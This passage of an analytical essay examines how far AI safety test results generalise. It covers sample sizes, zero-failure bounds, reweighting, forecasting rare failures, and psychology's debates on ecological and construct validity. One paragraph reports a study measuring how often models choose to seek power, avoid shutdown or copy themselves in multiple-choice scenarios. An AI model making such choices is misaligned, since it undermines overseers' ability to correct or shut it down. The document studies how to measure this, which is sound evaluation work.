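Some of the test sets seem to be small. On extremism, three recent models scored 100%, 98.1% and 94.3%, which are the scores that zero, one and three failures in a set of 53 conversations would produce. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.5 Instant's 94.3% and its predecessor's 100%. Even a perfect score on a set of that size would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5% on similar prompts.

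Selecting prompts that earlier models handled badly also makes comparisons between models less fair. Imagine two models that fail equally often in real use. The old one fails on half of all requests about stalking and never on requests about poisons, while the new one does the reverse. A test built from the old model's failures will contain only requests about stalking. The old model will fail half of them and the new one none, so the new model will look much safer. Developers can reduce this bias by adding the new model's failures to the set, but they must first run it on other prompts to find them.

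Results from tests selected this way can still be useful. OpenAI reported how much an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced bad replies in sensitive conversations, both on difficult test conversations and in real traffic, so the two can be compared. The table gives the failure rates on the tests and both reductions.

| Subject | Test failure rate, before and after | Reduction on the test | Reduction in real traffic |
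|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The update brought large improvements both in the tests and in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm, the improvements were similar in size, but the other two tests overstated the improvement in traffic. Sycophancy also fell by similar amounts in tests and in real traffic when OpenAI released GPT-5. The main GPT-5 chat model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's on a fixed set of test messages, and the GPT-5 card reports reductions of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early measurements of real traffic.

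These cases are favourable because OpenAI had trained the models specifically to fix the problems it was measuring, and large improvements are easier to detect on any test. Across a wider range of failures, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 large changes in traffic, while deployment simulation predicted 12.

OpenAI also uses hard prompts to test for factual errors. It tested GPT-5 on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, but for GPT-5.5 Instant it used three harder sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose these sets to make progress easier for researchers to detect, and says the results do not show how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong.

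In another test, a model plays a distressed user and responds to the chatbot, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, which a fixed transcript doesn't allow. OpenAI scores every reply, not just the last one. GPT-5.5 Instant followed OpenAI's rules in 91.3% of replies on self-harm and 96.3% on emotional reliance. Both scores were slightly lower than its predecessor's, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users. It says it will investigate the discrepancy.

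### What zero failures can prove

Random samples and stress tests face the same arithmetic when they find nothing wrong. If a model fails on each prompt with probability p, and one result has no bearing on the next, the chance that it passes n prompts without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that gives the earlier figure of 0.57%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation, here 0.58%.

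A model can pass all 520 prompts and still have a higher failure rate than many people expect. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing them all, since 0.999⁵²⁰ is about 0.59. For a model that fails once in 10,000, the chance is 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a test needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching the first model and about 30,000 to have the same chance of catching the second. If people send a chatbot a million such requests a year, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 harmful replies.

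Testing with harder prompts reduces the number of conversations needed to find a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations about medication, but in one of every 20 when the user has mentioned an overdose. A tester who uses only conversations that mention an overdose needs about 60 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. A model that refuses one request for a fake passport will probably refuse nine rewordings of it. By the paper's calculation, if the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts are worth roughly 270 independent ones. With groups of 25, they are worth about 150.

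Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to make such corrections. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic gave unusually exact numbers. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one response to each of the four prompts was bad, to 1.2%, if all five were. The same paper reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one yes-or-no harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

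### When one failure outweighs a clean test

People who run stress tests often say they learn more from one failure than from hundreds of safe replies, which is true only if failures are rare enough.

To see why, suppose that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a worrying failure rate, p, or an acceptable one, half as high. The tester then runs 520 independent prompts. If the model never fails, the odds in favour of the worrying rate change by a factor of

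[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]⁵²⁰

If it fails exactly once, the factor is

2 × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]⁵¹⁹

The 2 is there because a given failure is twice as likely under the worrying rate. The other part reflects the 519 safe replies, which are slightly less likely under that rate. The table shows how probable the worrying rate is after each result, starting from 50%.

| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | After no failures | After one failure |
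|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

If the worrying failure rate is one in 10,000, a test with no failures is little evidence of safety, because even an unsafe model would almost certainly pass. One failure is much more informative. If the worrying rate is one in 100, the tester would expect about five failures from an unsafe model, so a test with none is strong evidence of safety. Even a single failure is reassuring, because it is fewer than either rate would predict.

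With 520 prompts, a clean test and a failure carry equal evidence when the worrying rate is about one in 750, and a failure carries more when the rate is lower. Doubling the number of prompts halves the rate at which they are equal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* correctly emphasises that at one in 100 a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure. But at that rate both results point towards safety, so the clean test isn't outweighing any evidence of danger.

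The standard of proof should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A test with no failures must then lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. By the paper's calculation, this takes 915 prompts if the failure rate of concern is one in 100, but about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000. None of the constructed test sets it examined was close to that size.

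A single failure is stronger evidence of whether a model can do something at all than of how often it does it. If a developer claims that its safeguards stop a chatbot from giving bomb instructions, one confirmed and repeatable set of instructions refutes the claim. No number of refusals can prove it, because another prompt might still get the instructions.

A skilled attacker can also make a clean test result more informative. Suppose a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A test with ordinary prompts would require about 4,400 safe replies in a row to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000.

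However, this only works if the team succeeds much more often against unsafe models. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attack reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. These percentages are the paper's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real team. To do so, developers would need to test the team on a model known to have the flaw and another known to be acceptable. Counting each of an attacker's messages as a separate trial would also be a mistake, because an expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one after reading the last reply, has carried out one attack.

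### Turning stress-test results into real-world rates

Critics are right that the raw results of stress tests cannot show how often a product fails in real use, but testers can correct for an unrealistic mix of prompts if they know how it differs from real traffic.

The simplest correction is stratified sampling, which weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of traffic. Take again the chatbot that fails on 25% of crisis messages, which are 0.2% of its traffic, and on 0.01% of everything else, for a true overall rate of about 0.06%. A tester who sends 500 crisis prompts and 500 ordinary ones would estimate it as

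R = 0.002 × (failure rate on crisis prompts) + 0.998 × (failure rate on ordinary prompts)

Importance weighting applies the same idea to individual prompts. Each prompt x gets a weight equal to its probability in real traffic, P(x), divided by its probability in the test, Q(x). If h(x) is 1 when the chatbot fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate from n prompts is

R ≈ (1/n) × [h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)P(xₙ)/Q(xₙ)]

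In the example, crisis prompts make up half the test but 0.2% of traffic, so each has a weight of 0.004. Each ordinary prompt has a weight of 1.996. If the chatbot fails on 125 of the crisis prompts and none of the ordinary ones, both methods give an estimated failure rate of 0.05%.

That is close to the truth, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary prompts. With 125 failures in 500, the crisis failure rate is probably between 21% and 29%. Multiplied by 0.002, that adds between 0.04% and 0.06% to the overall rate, which is precise enough for most purposes. Zero failures in 500 ordinary prompts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Since ordinary messages make up nearly all traffic, the overall rate could be more than 0.6%, ten times the true figure.

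The same weakness appears if one result changes. If the chatbot had failed on one ordinary prompt, the estimate would have risen from 0.05% to 0.25%, whereas one more failure on a crisis prompt would have raised it by only 0.0004 percentage points.

The tester should therefore use more ordinary prompts. To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible with a fixed number of prompts, the tester should allocate them to each group in proportion to its share of traffic multiplied by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the group's failure rate. Here this would mean about 80 crisis prompts and 920 ordinary ones, so crisis prompts would still be 40 times as common in the test as in real traffic. A test consisting mainly of crisis prompts would be a poor way to estimate the overall rate but a very good way to find out how the chatbot treats people in crisis, which may be what the tester wants to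 know.

Reweighting has two other requirements that are hard to meet. The test must include every kind of prompt that can cause a failure in real traffic, which a collection of purely harmful requests does not. Within each group, the test prompts must also be typical of what users send, and OpenAI's challenging prompts are not. GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 12% of the self-harm conversations, and in October 2025 about 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Multiplying these figures gives six failures per 100,000 messages, which is probably too high because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. A better estimate would require the failure rate on a random sample of messages about suicide.

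OpenAI does make a rough correction for difficulty in its test for gender bias, which checks whether a chatbot responds differently to, say, users named Brian and Ashley. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten. The resulting score for GPT-5.5 Instant is 0.0101. This method assumes that hard prompts produce ten times as much bias as ordinary ones for every model. If a new model improves only on easier prompts, the adjusted score won't reflect the improvement.

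### Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

Even a test with the right mix of prompts may be too small. A tester might try 1,000 prompts before release, while users send billions afterwards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk from prompts that a small test misses.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can use it to measure how close a model came to failing, while an ordinary test records only whether it failed.

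The researchers estimate the probability for every prompt in a test and look at the ten highest. They convert each probability p into a score, s = −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line under certain conditions. The line has the form

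log(1/n) = a × s + b

where s is the score that one prompt in n reaches. After fitting a and b, the researchers extend the line to a much larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

In practice, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent in the most dangerous prompt's odds of producing a harmful answer shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose those odds are one in a million (10⁶) for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁴) for the most dangerous in 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will fall to about 2.7 for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the most dangerous in 100,000. That last prompt would produce a harmful answer about one time in 60, although no prompt the tester tried did so more than one time in 10,000.

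The researchers can also use the same line to forecast how many prompts exceed a chosen level of danger, and how likely it is that at least one harmful answer appears in n replies. This second risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on up to 90,000 others. For the most dangerous prompt, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, that share rose to 86%.

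The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by factors of thousands. A simpler method, which assumes all the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

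The advantage was much larger for forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a given level of danger. The new method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler one by a factor of 2,000 or more. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes little computation. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. There, the method predicted whether any prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and it was right 75% of the time.

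The researchers also tried the new method on failures that do not require an attacker. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions that let it choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice, the new method was off by 5 percentage points on average and the simpler one by 12. When no system prompt in the small test had led to a bad choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

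Forecasts of this kind can help people who run stress tests decide which attacks deserve more effort. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the choice made a large difference, they were right 79% of the time.

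The method still needs representative prompts, because it assumes that the test prompts and the prompts after release come from the same distribution. Results on 1,000 prompts from one attack-writing model can therefore forecast results on 100,000 more from that model, but not on the prompts people will type. The researchers suggest getting a realistic sample from past traffic or a small trial release. They also checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require extrapolating a thousand times further. Real attackers can also read a refusal and try something else, while the attackers in these experiments never learned from their failures.

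## The case for judging a test by the claim it supports

Psychologists argued about how realistic tests need to be long before chatbots existed. Critics complained that laboratory experiments, in which people memorised nonsense syllables or cats escaped from boxes, were too unlike everyday life to explain it. Many psychologists eventually concluded that resembling everyday life is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to be a good guide to it. On this view, whether a test is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from the result.

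### Sampling situations as carefully as people

The most demanding case for realism came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) explains the "double standard" that Brunswik, his former teacher, saw in the psychology of the 1940s. Psychologists studied large numbers of people because they wanted conclusions about people in general, but they paid little attention to how many situations they studied. To find out how accurately people judge personality, a psychologist might have several hundred people assess the same person. The results would support conclusions about how accurately people in general judge that person, but not about how accurately they judge others. A safety benchmark that compares dozens of models on variations of a single jailbreak has the same flaw.

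Brunswik held that researchers may generalise only to the kinds of people and situations they have sampled, and he called his approach representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his 1944 study of how well people judge size. For four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object, and the study collected 180 such situations. According to Hoffrage and Hertwig, Brunswik admitted that they might not perfectly represent life, but thought they came closer than any laboratory design could. OpenAI follows the same principle when it draws messages at random from ChatGPT's logs.

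Brunswik also objected to how experimenters combined the features of a situation. If every object in an experiment is the same distance away, a larger object always makes a larger image on the eye, so the researcher can't tell whether the observer is responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. Combining every size with every distance solves that problem but can create combinations that never occur in life. Safety testers take the same risk when they insert every forbidden request into every jailbreak template, since real attackers may use certain jailbreaks only for certain requests.

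An experiment might be unrealistic because it over-represents something rare, which Brunswik compared to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality", or because it contains something that exists only in the laboratory. Meta's spokesman drew the same distinction when he called the Journal's scenario not just fringe but hypothetical. Reweighting can correct for a rare case, but a case that never occurs should have a weight of zero. Meta's figure of 0.02% suggests that sexual content did occur in replies to teenagers, though rarely, but it doesn't show whether any real conversation went the way the Journal's did.

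A serious difficulty with representative design, which Brunswik acknowledged, is that the researcher must first define the population of situations to sample. His 1944 study did not define it precisely. For ChatGPT, the population could be all messages, messages from teenagers or messages from people in crisis, and a sample that represents one of these populations does not represent the others. In the earlier example, the failure rate was 0.06% for all messages and 25% for messages from people in crisis.

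The researcher must also decide which features matter. Brunswik's critics asked how anyone could sample rat mazes. Hammond answers that researchers need a theory of which features would change the result. In the 1930s, mazes usually had one path that always led to a reward and another that never did. Brunswik thought animals in nature rarely have such certainty, so he varied how reliably each path paid off and found that this affected what rats learned. A chatbot tester might suspect that the length of a conversation matters and the user's spelling does not, but would have to check.

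As a compromise, Hammond proposed that researchers construct artificial cases with the statistical properties of real ones. In a 1987 study of how 21 engineers judged road safety, he and his colleagues described 40 highways by ten features, such as lane width. They presented these as films, bar graphs or formulas, but kept the combinations of features found on actual roads. AI testers could do something similar by writing prompts that match real use in topic, length and number of turns, if developers published those statistics. Hammond also predicted that recordings would settle the debate, because researchers could, for example, study weather forecasters by replaying their radar displays. OpenAI's deployment simulation is close to what he had in mind, but the debate continues.

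### How "ecological validity" came to mean realism

Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation between a cue and the thing it signals, which is a much narrower idea than realism. People rely on cues because they cannot directly observe many of the things they need to know.

Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge predicting whether a defendant will abscond on bail. One cue is whether the defendant has strong ties to the community. Suppose that 5 of 50 defendants with strong ties abscond, as do 20 of 50 without them. The cue's ecological validity is the correlation between weak ties and absconding, here about 0.35, where 0 would mean the cue was useless and 1 that it was perfect. Similarly, the ecological validity of the word "suicide" in a chatbot conversation would be how well it indicates that the user is in danger. Brunswik applied the term to cues and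 used a separate term, "representative design", for experiments with realistic situations.

The meaning then shifted. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term to mean how well experimental findings generalise outside the laboratory. In 1977, the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner defined it as the extent to which the subjects' environment has the properties the investigator supposes it has. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, point out that Bronfenbrenner's definition does not require an experiment to resemble ordinary life. An unfamiliar laboratory room is a suitable place to study how young children react to unfamiliar places, though not how they behave at home. Many later writers nevertheless used the term simply to demand realism.

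Hammond thought this had made the term almost meaningless. Researchers would call their own work ecologically valid, or someone else's invalid, based on whether it resembled the "real world", a concept he considered absurd because nobody had specified its properties. Holleman and colleagues agree, and found researchers applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, often without defining it.

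They trace the underlying problem to an argument about cats at the end of the 19th century. Edward Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pressing a latch, and timed their escapes. His critic Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming anything concretely wrong with them. An AI company is in Mills's position if it calls a test unrealistic without identifying a feature that would change the result.

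Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the situation they care about. A researcher might study attention while people bake a cake or sit in a waiting room, instead of "real-world" attention. A safety tester could likewise replace a claim about real-world safety with one about how ChatGPT responds when adults ask about medication doses in their first message.

The change of meaning is not necessarily a problem. Kihlstrom regards both uses as legitimate, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that ideas naturally evolve. Its larger criticism is that researchers use ecological validity as a "checkbox" to approve their own work or a "cudgel" to attack other people's.

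### Looking like daily life and predicting it

Neuropsychologists, who use tests to assess how the brain is working, distinguish two meanings of "ecological validity". Verisimilitude is how closely a test resembles daily life, and veridicality is how well its scores predict what people do there. Researchers can check whether tests that resemble daily life more closely also predict behavior better, as one would naturally expect.

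Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, gave two kinds of test to 93 adults aged 60 to 85 who lived independently. The first was designed to imitate the demands of daily life. Participants had ten minutes to work on six small tasks. They could not finish them all, but had to attempt each one and never do two of the same type in a row. The second was a set of traditional, more abstract tests, such as alternating between numbers and letters or listing words that begin with a given letter.

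The researchers compared both sets of scores with three measures of everyday functioning: a questionnaire, practical laboratory tasks such as making change, and three weeks of tasks at home. The abstract tests predicted all three measures. The lifelike test predicted only the tasks at home, and it added nothing to that prediction once the researchers accounted for the abstract tests.

One likely reason is that the lifelike test gives inconsistent scores. Earlier studies found a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.48 between people's scores when they took it twice, compared with 0.90 for the abstract tests. In standard measurement theory, a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of this retest correlation, which is below 0.7 for the lifelike test and about 0.95 for the abstract ones. A long, realistic chatbot conversation could have the same weakness if testers can run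 only a few of them.

The study involved healthy older people, so the result might differ for patients with brain injuries. But it shows why researchers need to measure a test's predictive power instead of inferring it from the test's appearance. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) examined 32 studies that claimed to show the ecological validity of a new, lifelike test. Only 19 based the claim on predicting how people function. The others relied on evidence such as correlations with other tests or comments from participants. AI researchers who give language models questionnaires likewise want to know whether the answers predict behaviour.

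Memory research offers another example of an artificial test that turned out to be useful. *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* (Kvavilashvili and Ellis, 2004) describes an 1897 experiment by Adolf Jost in which people studied nonsense syllables. They recalled three times as much when they spread 24 repetitions over twelve days as when they spread them over three. Later researchers found that spacing out practice also helped students in classrooms and postal workers learning to type postcodes.

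Realistic studies can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Psychologists have studied how people remember to do things by asking them to post a card or make a phone call on a certain day. If someone doesn't do it, the researcher may not know whether they forgot or just couldn't be bothered. Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that it matters more whether a study's findings generalise than whether the study looks natural, but they warn that relatively few artificial studies have shown that their findings generalise. They put the burden of proving this on the researchers who run such studies.

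### Experiments that show what can happen

In his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, Mook questioned whether an experiment needs to generalise to ordinary life. He argued that researchers often want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, not to estimate what happens elsewhere.

One of his examples is Harry Harlow's experiment with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one made of wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys preferred to cling to the cloth mother even when only the wire one provided milk. No monkey in the wild has a wire mother, but the experiment was still evidence against the theory that infants become attached to their mothers only because their mothers feed them.

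Mook also thought that artificial findings could be interesting because they show "what can occur, even if it rarely does". Many stress tests have this purpose, including the Government Accountability Office's attempts to obtain attack plans from chatbots. Such a test can serve its purpose even if most users never ask for attack plans.

Artificial conditions can make a result more convincing. Suppose a tester begins every message with "I am 13", which few real children would do. If the chatbot still agrees to sexual role-play, the failure is worse because the chatbot had a clearer warning than it would usually get.

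Claims about how often something happens in ordinary life still need representative prompts, or a correction for unrepresentative ones, because Mook's defence does not cover them.

Defenders of representative design reply that an artificial experiment may change the process it is supposed to study. Dhami and colleagues explain Brunswik's view that people constantly substitute one cue for another. A judge who knows nothing about a defendant's community ties, for example, may rely on the defendant's age instead. If an experimenter removes most of the usual cues or combines them in unnatural ways, people may behave as they never would elsewhere. The experiment would then be a poor test even of a theory about how people make judgements.

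Research on overconfidence supports this reply. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting found that people were overconfident on general-knowledge questions that researchers had selected in the usual way. The overconfidence disappeared when people compared randomly chosen German cities. Researchers tend to pick questions with surprising answers, so rules of thumb that normally work fail on those questions.

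A chatbot might recognise that a teenager is in distress after weeks of conversation but miss the danger in a single message. It might also do better on the single message if the tester states the danger more plainly than a teenager would. Either way, the test could misrepresent how the chatbot handles distress, as well as how often distress comes up.

This reply is weaker against a simple demonstration that a product can fail, because if testers get a harmful answer through the ordinary app, a user who types the same messages could get one too. It is stronger against tests that place a model in an invented situation with imitation tools, because perhaps no user could ever produce the same conditions. Dhami and colleagues recommend "informed judgment, instead of dogmatism" in deciding when an experiment needs representative design.

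### From a score to a conclusion

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities and traits, have developed a more systematic way to make that judgement. They often want to measure a construct, such as intelligence or anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two traditional criteria to AI. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give results that can be told apart (discriminant validity). The simplest model for this treats each score as a mixture of the construct and everything else:

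x = λθ + e

Here x is a model's score on one benchmark, θ is its level of the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and e is error. If several benchmarks reflect the same θ, models that do well on one should do well on the others. But two safety tests might also agree because they share the same unrealistic style of prompt, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

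In 1989, the psychometrician Samuel Messick argued that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a test's scores and the actions they base on them, not a property of the test itself. He identified two main ways for a test to go wrong. It can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a self-harm test does if it contains only explicit requests and no conversations that build up gradually. Or it can measure something irrelevant, as when a chatbot fails because it mishandles the multiple-choice format.

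Michael Kane later turned this into a practical method. He asks testers to set out every step between the score and the conclusion, then look for evidence for each one. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant broke its rules in 12% of the self-harm conversations in its challenging prompts. Someone might conclude that ChatGPT mishandles about one in eight conversations about self-harm, and that schools should therefore block it. That argument has four steps.

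- **Scoring** goes from the replies to the 12%. It assumes that the grader correctly identified the failures. If a third of the flagged replies were actually acceptable, and the grader missed nothing, the true figure would be 8%.
- **Generalisation** goes from these particular conversations to all the hard conversations that OpenAI could have selected in the same way. It assumes that the test contained enough of them and that they were sufficiently varied. If there were 100 independent conversations, for instance, a result of 12% would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 20%.
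- **Extrapolation** goes from hard conversations in a test to ordinary conversations in the product. It assumes that users' conversations about self-harm are about as difficult as OpenAI's test cases, and that ChatGPT's filters, which OpenAI left out of the test, make no difference.
- **Decision** goes from the failure rate in the product to the conclusion that schools should block it. It depends on how much harm the failures do and whether students would turn to something better or worse.

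A complaint about unrepresentative prompts is an objection to extrapolating from the test to ordinary use. Here the complaint is justified, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. But it does not affect the scoring or the generalisation to other hard conversations, so the 12% can still be good evidence for a more modest conclusion.

| Conclusion from the 12% | What it requires besides correct grading | Do the prompts need to match real use? |
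|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes breaks the rules on self-harm | Nothing more | No |
| The model fails on about 12% of similarly hard conversations | Enough varied conversations | No |
| ChatGPT fails in about 12% of its conversations about self-harm | Typical conversations, and filters that make no difference | Yes |
| Schools should block ChatGPT | A reliable estimate of the risk to students, and a comparison with the alternatives | Yes, or the tester must correct for the difference |

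The same complaint can also apply to an earlier step, the generalisation, if the tester makes a stronger claim about where the prompts came from. In 2025, OpenAI described its challenging prompts as representative of production data. A reader who took this literally would treat the test as a sample of real traffic, so evidence that the prompts were unusually hard would also undermine the generalisation. OpenAI's later, narrower description avoids this problem. Disputes over extrapolation also arise outside OpenAI's own tests, as in the 2026 argument about a study of ChatGPT Health's advice on medical emergencies.

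A practical weakness of Kane's method is that testers cannot control what other people conclude. A researcher may claim only that a failure is possible, while a journalist writes a headline implying that it is common. Messick thought that judging validity included examining how people use the scores, so testers can't entirely avoid responsibility for misunderstandings they could have foreseen. They can at least publish the conclusion they think their evidence supports and the ones it doesn't.

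### How AI benchmarks choose their questions

AI researchers often leave this argument incomplete. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

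Many articles also lacked a settled definition of what was being measured. About 78% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues cite "harmlessness" as an example from alignment research.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed ones. On Messick and Kane's view, this isn't automatically a fault. The way researchers chose their questions is more worrying. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets. More than half used some targeted sampling, deliberately choosing examples from a defined range of tasks, which can be a good way to build a stress test.

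Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenient questions with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, which suits the students they were written for. Larger numbers are harder for language models, so a model's score on AIME doesn't show how well it would handle the same mathematics with larger numbers. The questions may therefore be unrepresentative when researchers use them to test a model.

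These percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The review also covers mostly tests of ability, and only 8.1% of it is alignment benchmarks, so safety tests alone might look better or worse.

Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the full range of tasks they care about and sample from it at random or by category. In Kane's terms, this strengthens the generalisation from the test questions to that range of tasks, but it does not show that the range matches what users do. Extrapolation needs evidence such as a comparison with a more realistic setting, which only 31.2% of the articles made. For a claim about how often a chatbot fails its users, that comparison usually requires records of real conversations, and developers hold most of them.

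## The case against treating usage logs as neutral evidence

Developers who answer a critical test with figures from their logs usually treat the logs as a plain record of how people use the product. Critics reply that a log is also a sample, which the product itself helps to shape. A failure rate calculated from a log can be misleading even if every conversation in it is genuine.

### Missing conversations

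OpenAI's deployment simulation uses logs unusually carefully, but its main sample excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had opted out, and traffic from enterprise customers, Codex and other companies' software. Williams and colleagues also studied only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models. They say their failure rates best represent this filtered traffic.

Some of these gaps could matter for safety. Someone about to confide something embarrassing has a reason to open a temporary chat, and someone worried about a medical result may upload it. Companion and role-play apps often reach their models through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model. But leaving out enterprise customers could also make ChatGPT look worse than it is, if those customers mostly want help with spreadsheets.

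If a log covers a share s of all traffic, the overall failure rate is

R = s × (rate inside the log) + (1 − s) × (rate outside it)

Suppose the log covers 70% of traffic and shows 10 failures per 100,000 replies. If the missing 30% has 50 failures per 100,000, the true rate is 22 per 100,000, more than twice the rate in the log. A larger sample from the same log would not help, because it would only measure the logged rate more precisely.

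Public collections also have gaps. Zheng and colleagues say that most of the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The logs covered about 12,000 users and a separate daily sample of conversations from April to September 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 22% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations, while programming made up 14.5% on WildChat and 5% on Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use.

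Copilot's logs are hardly neutral either. Copilot belonged to a search engine, and at the start of the study 62% of conversations were simple factual lookups. Two genuine logs can therefore differ sixfold in how much creative writing they contain, and neither represents real use as a whole.

Anthropic, by contrast, thinks public datasets skew towards casual use. Both claims could be true, because the same dataset can look too expert compared with one product's conversations and too casual compared with another's. Anthropic has its own users in mind, and a large share of their conversations are about software development.

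Companies also choose which parts of their logs to describe. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent usage reports from two AI companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content. Readers cannot tell from those reports how often people ask for it, which was the question in the dispute over Meta's chatbots.

### Failure rates that move while the model stays the same

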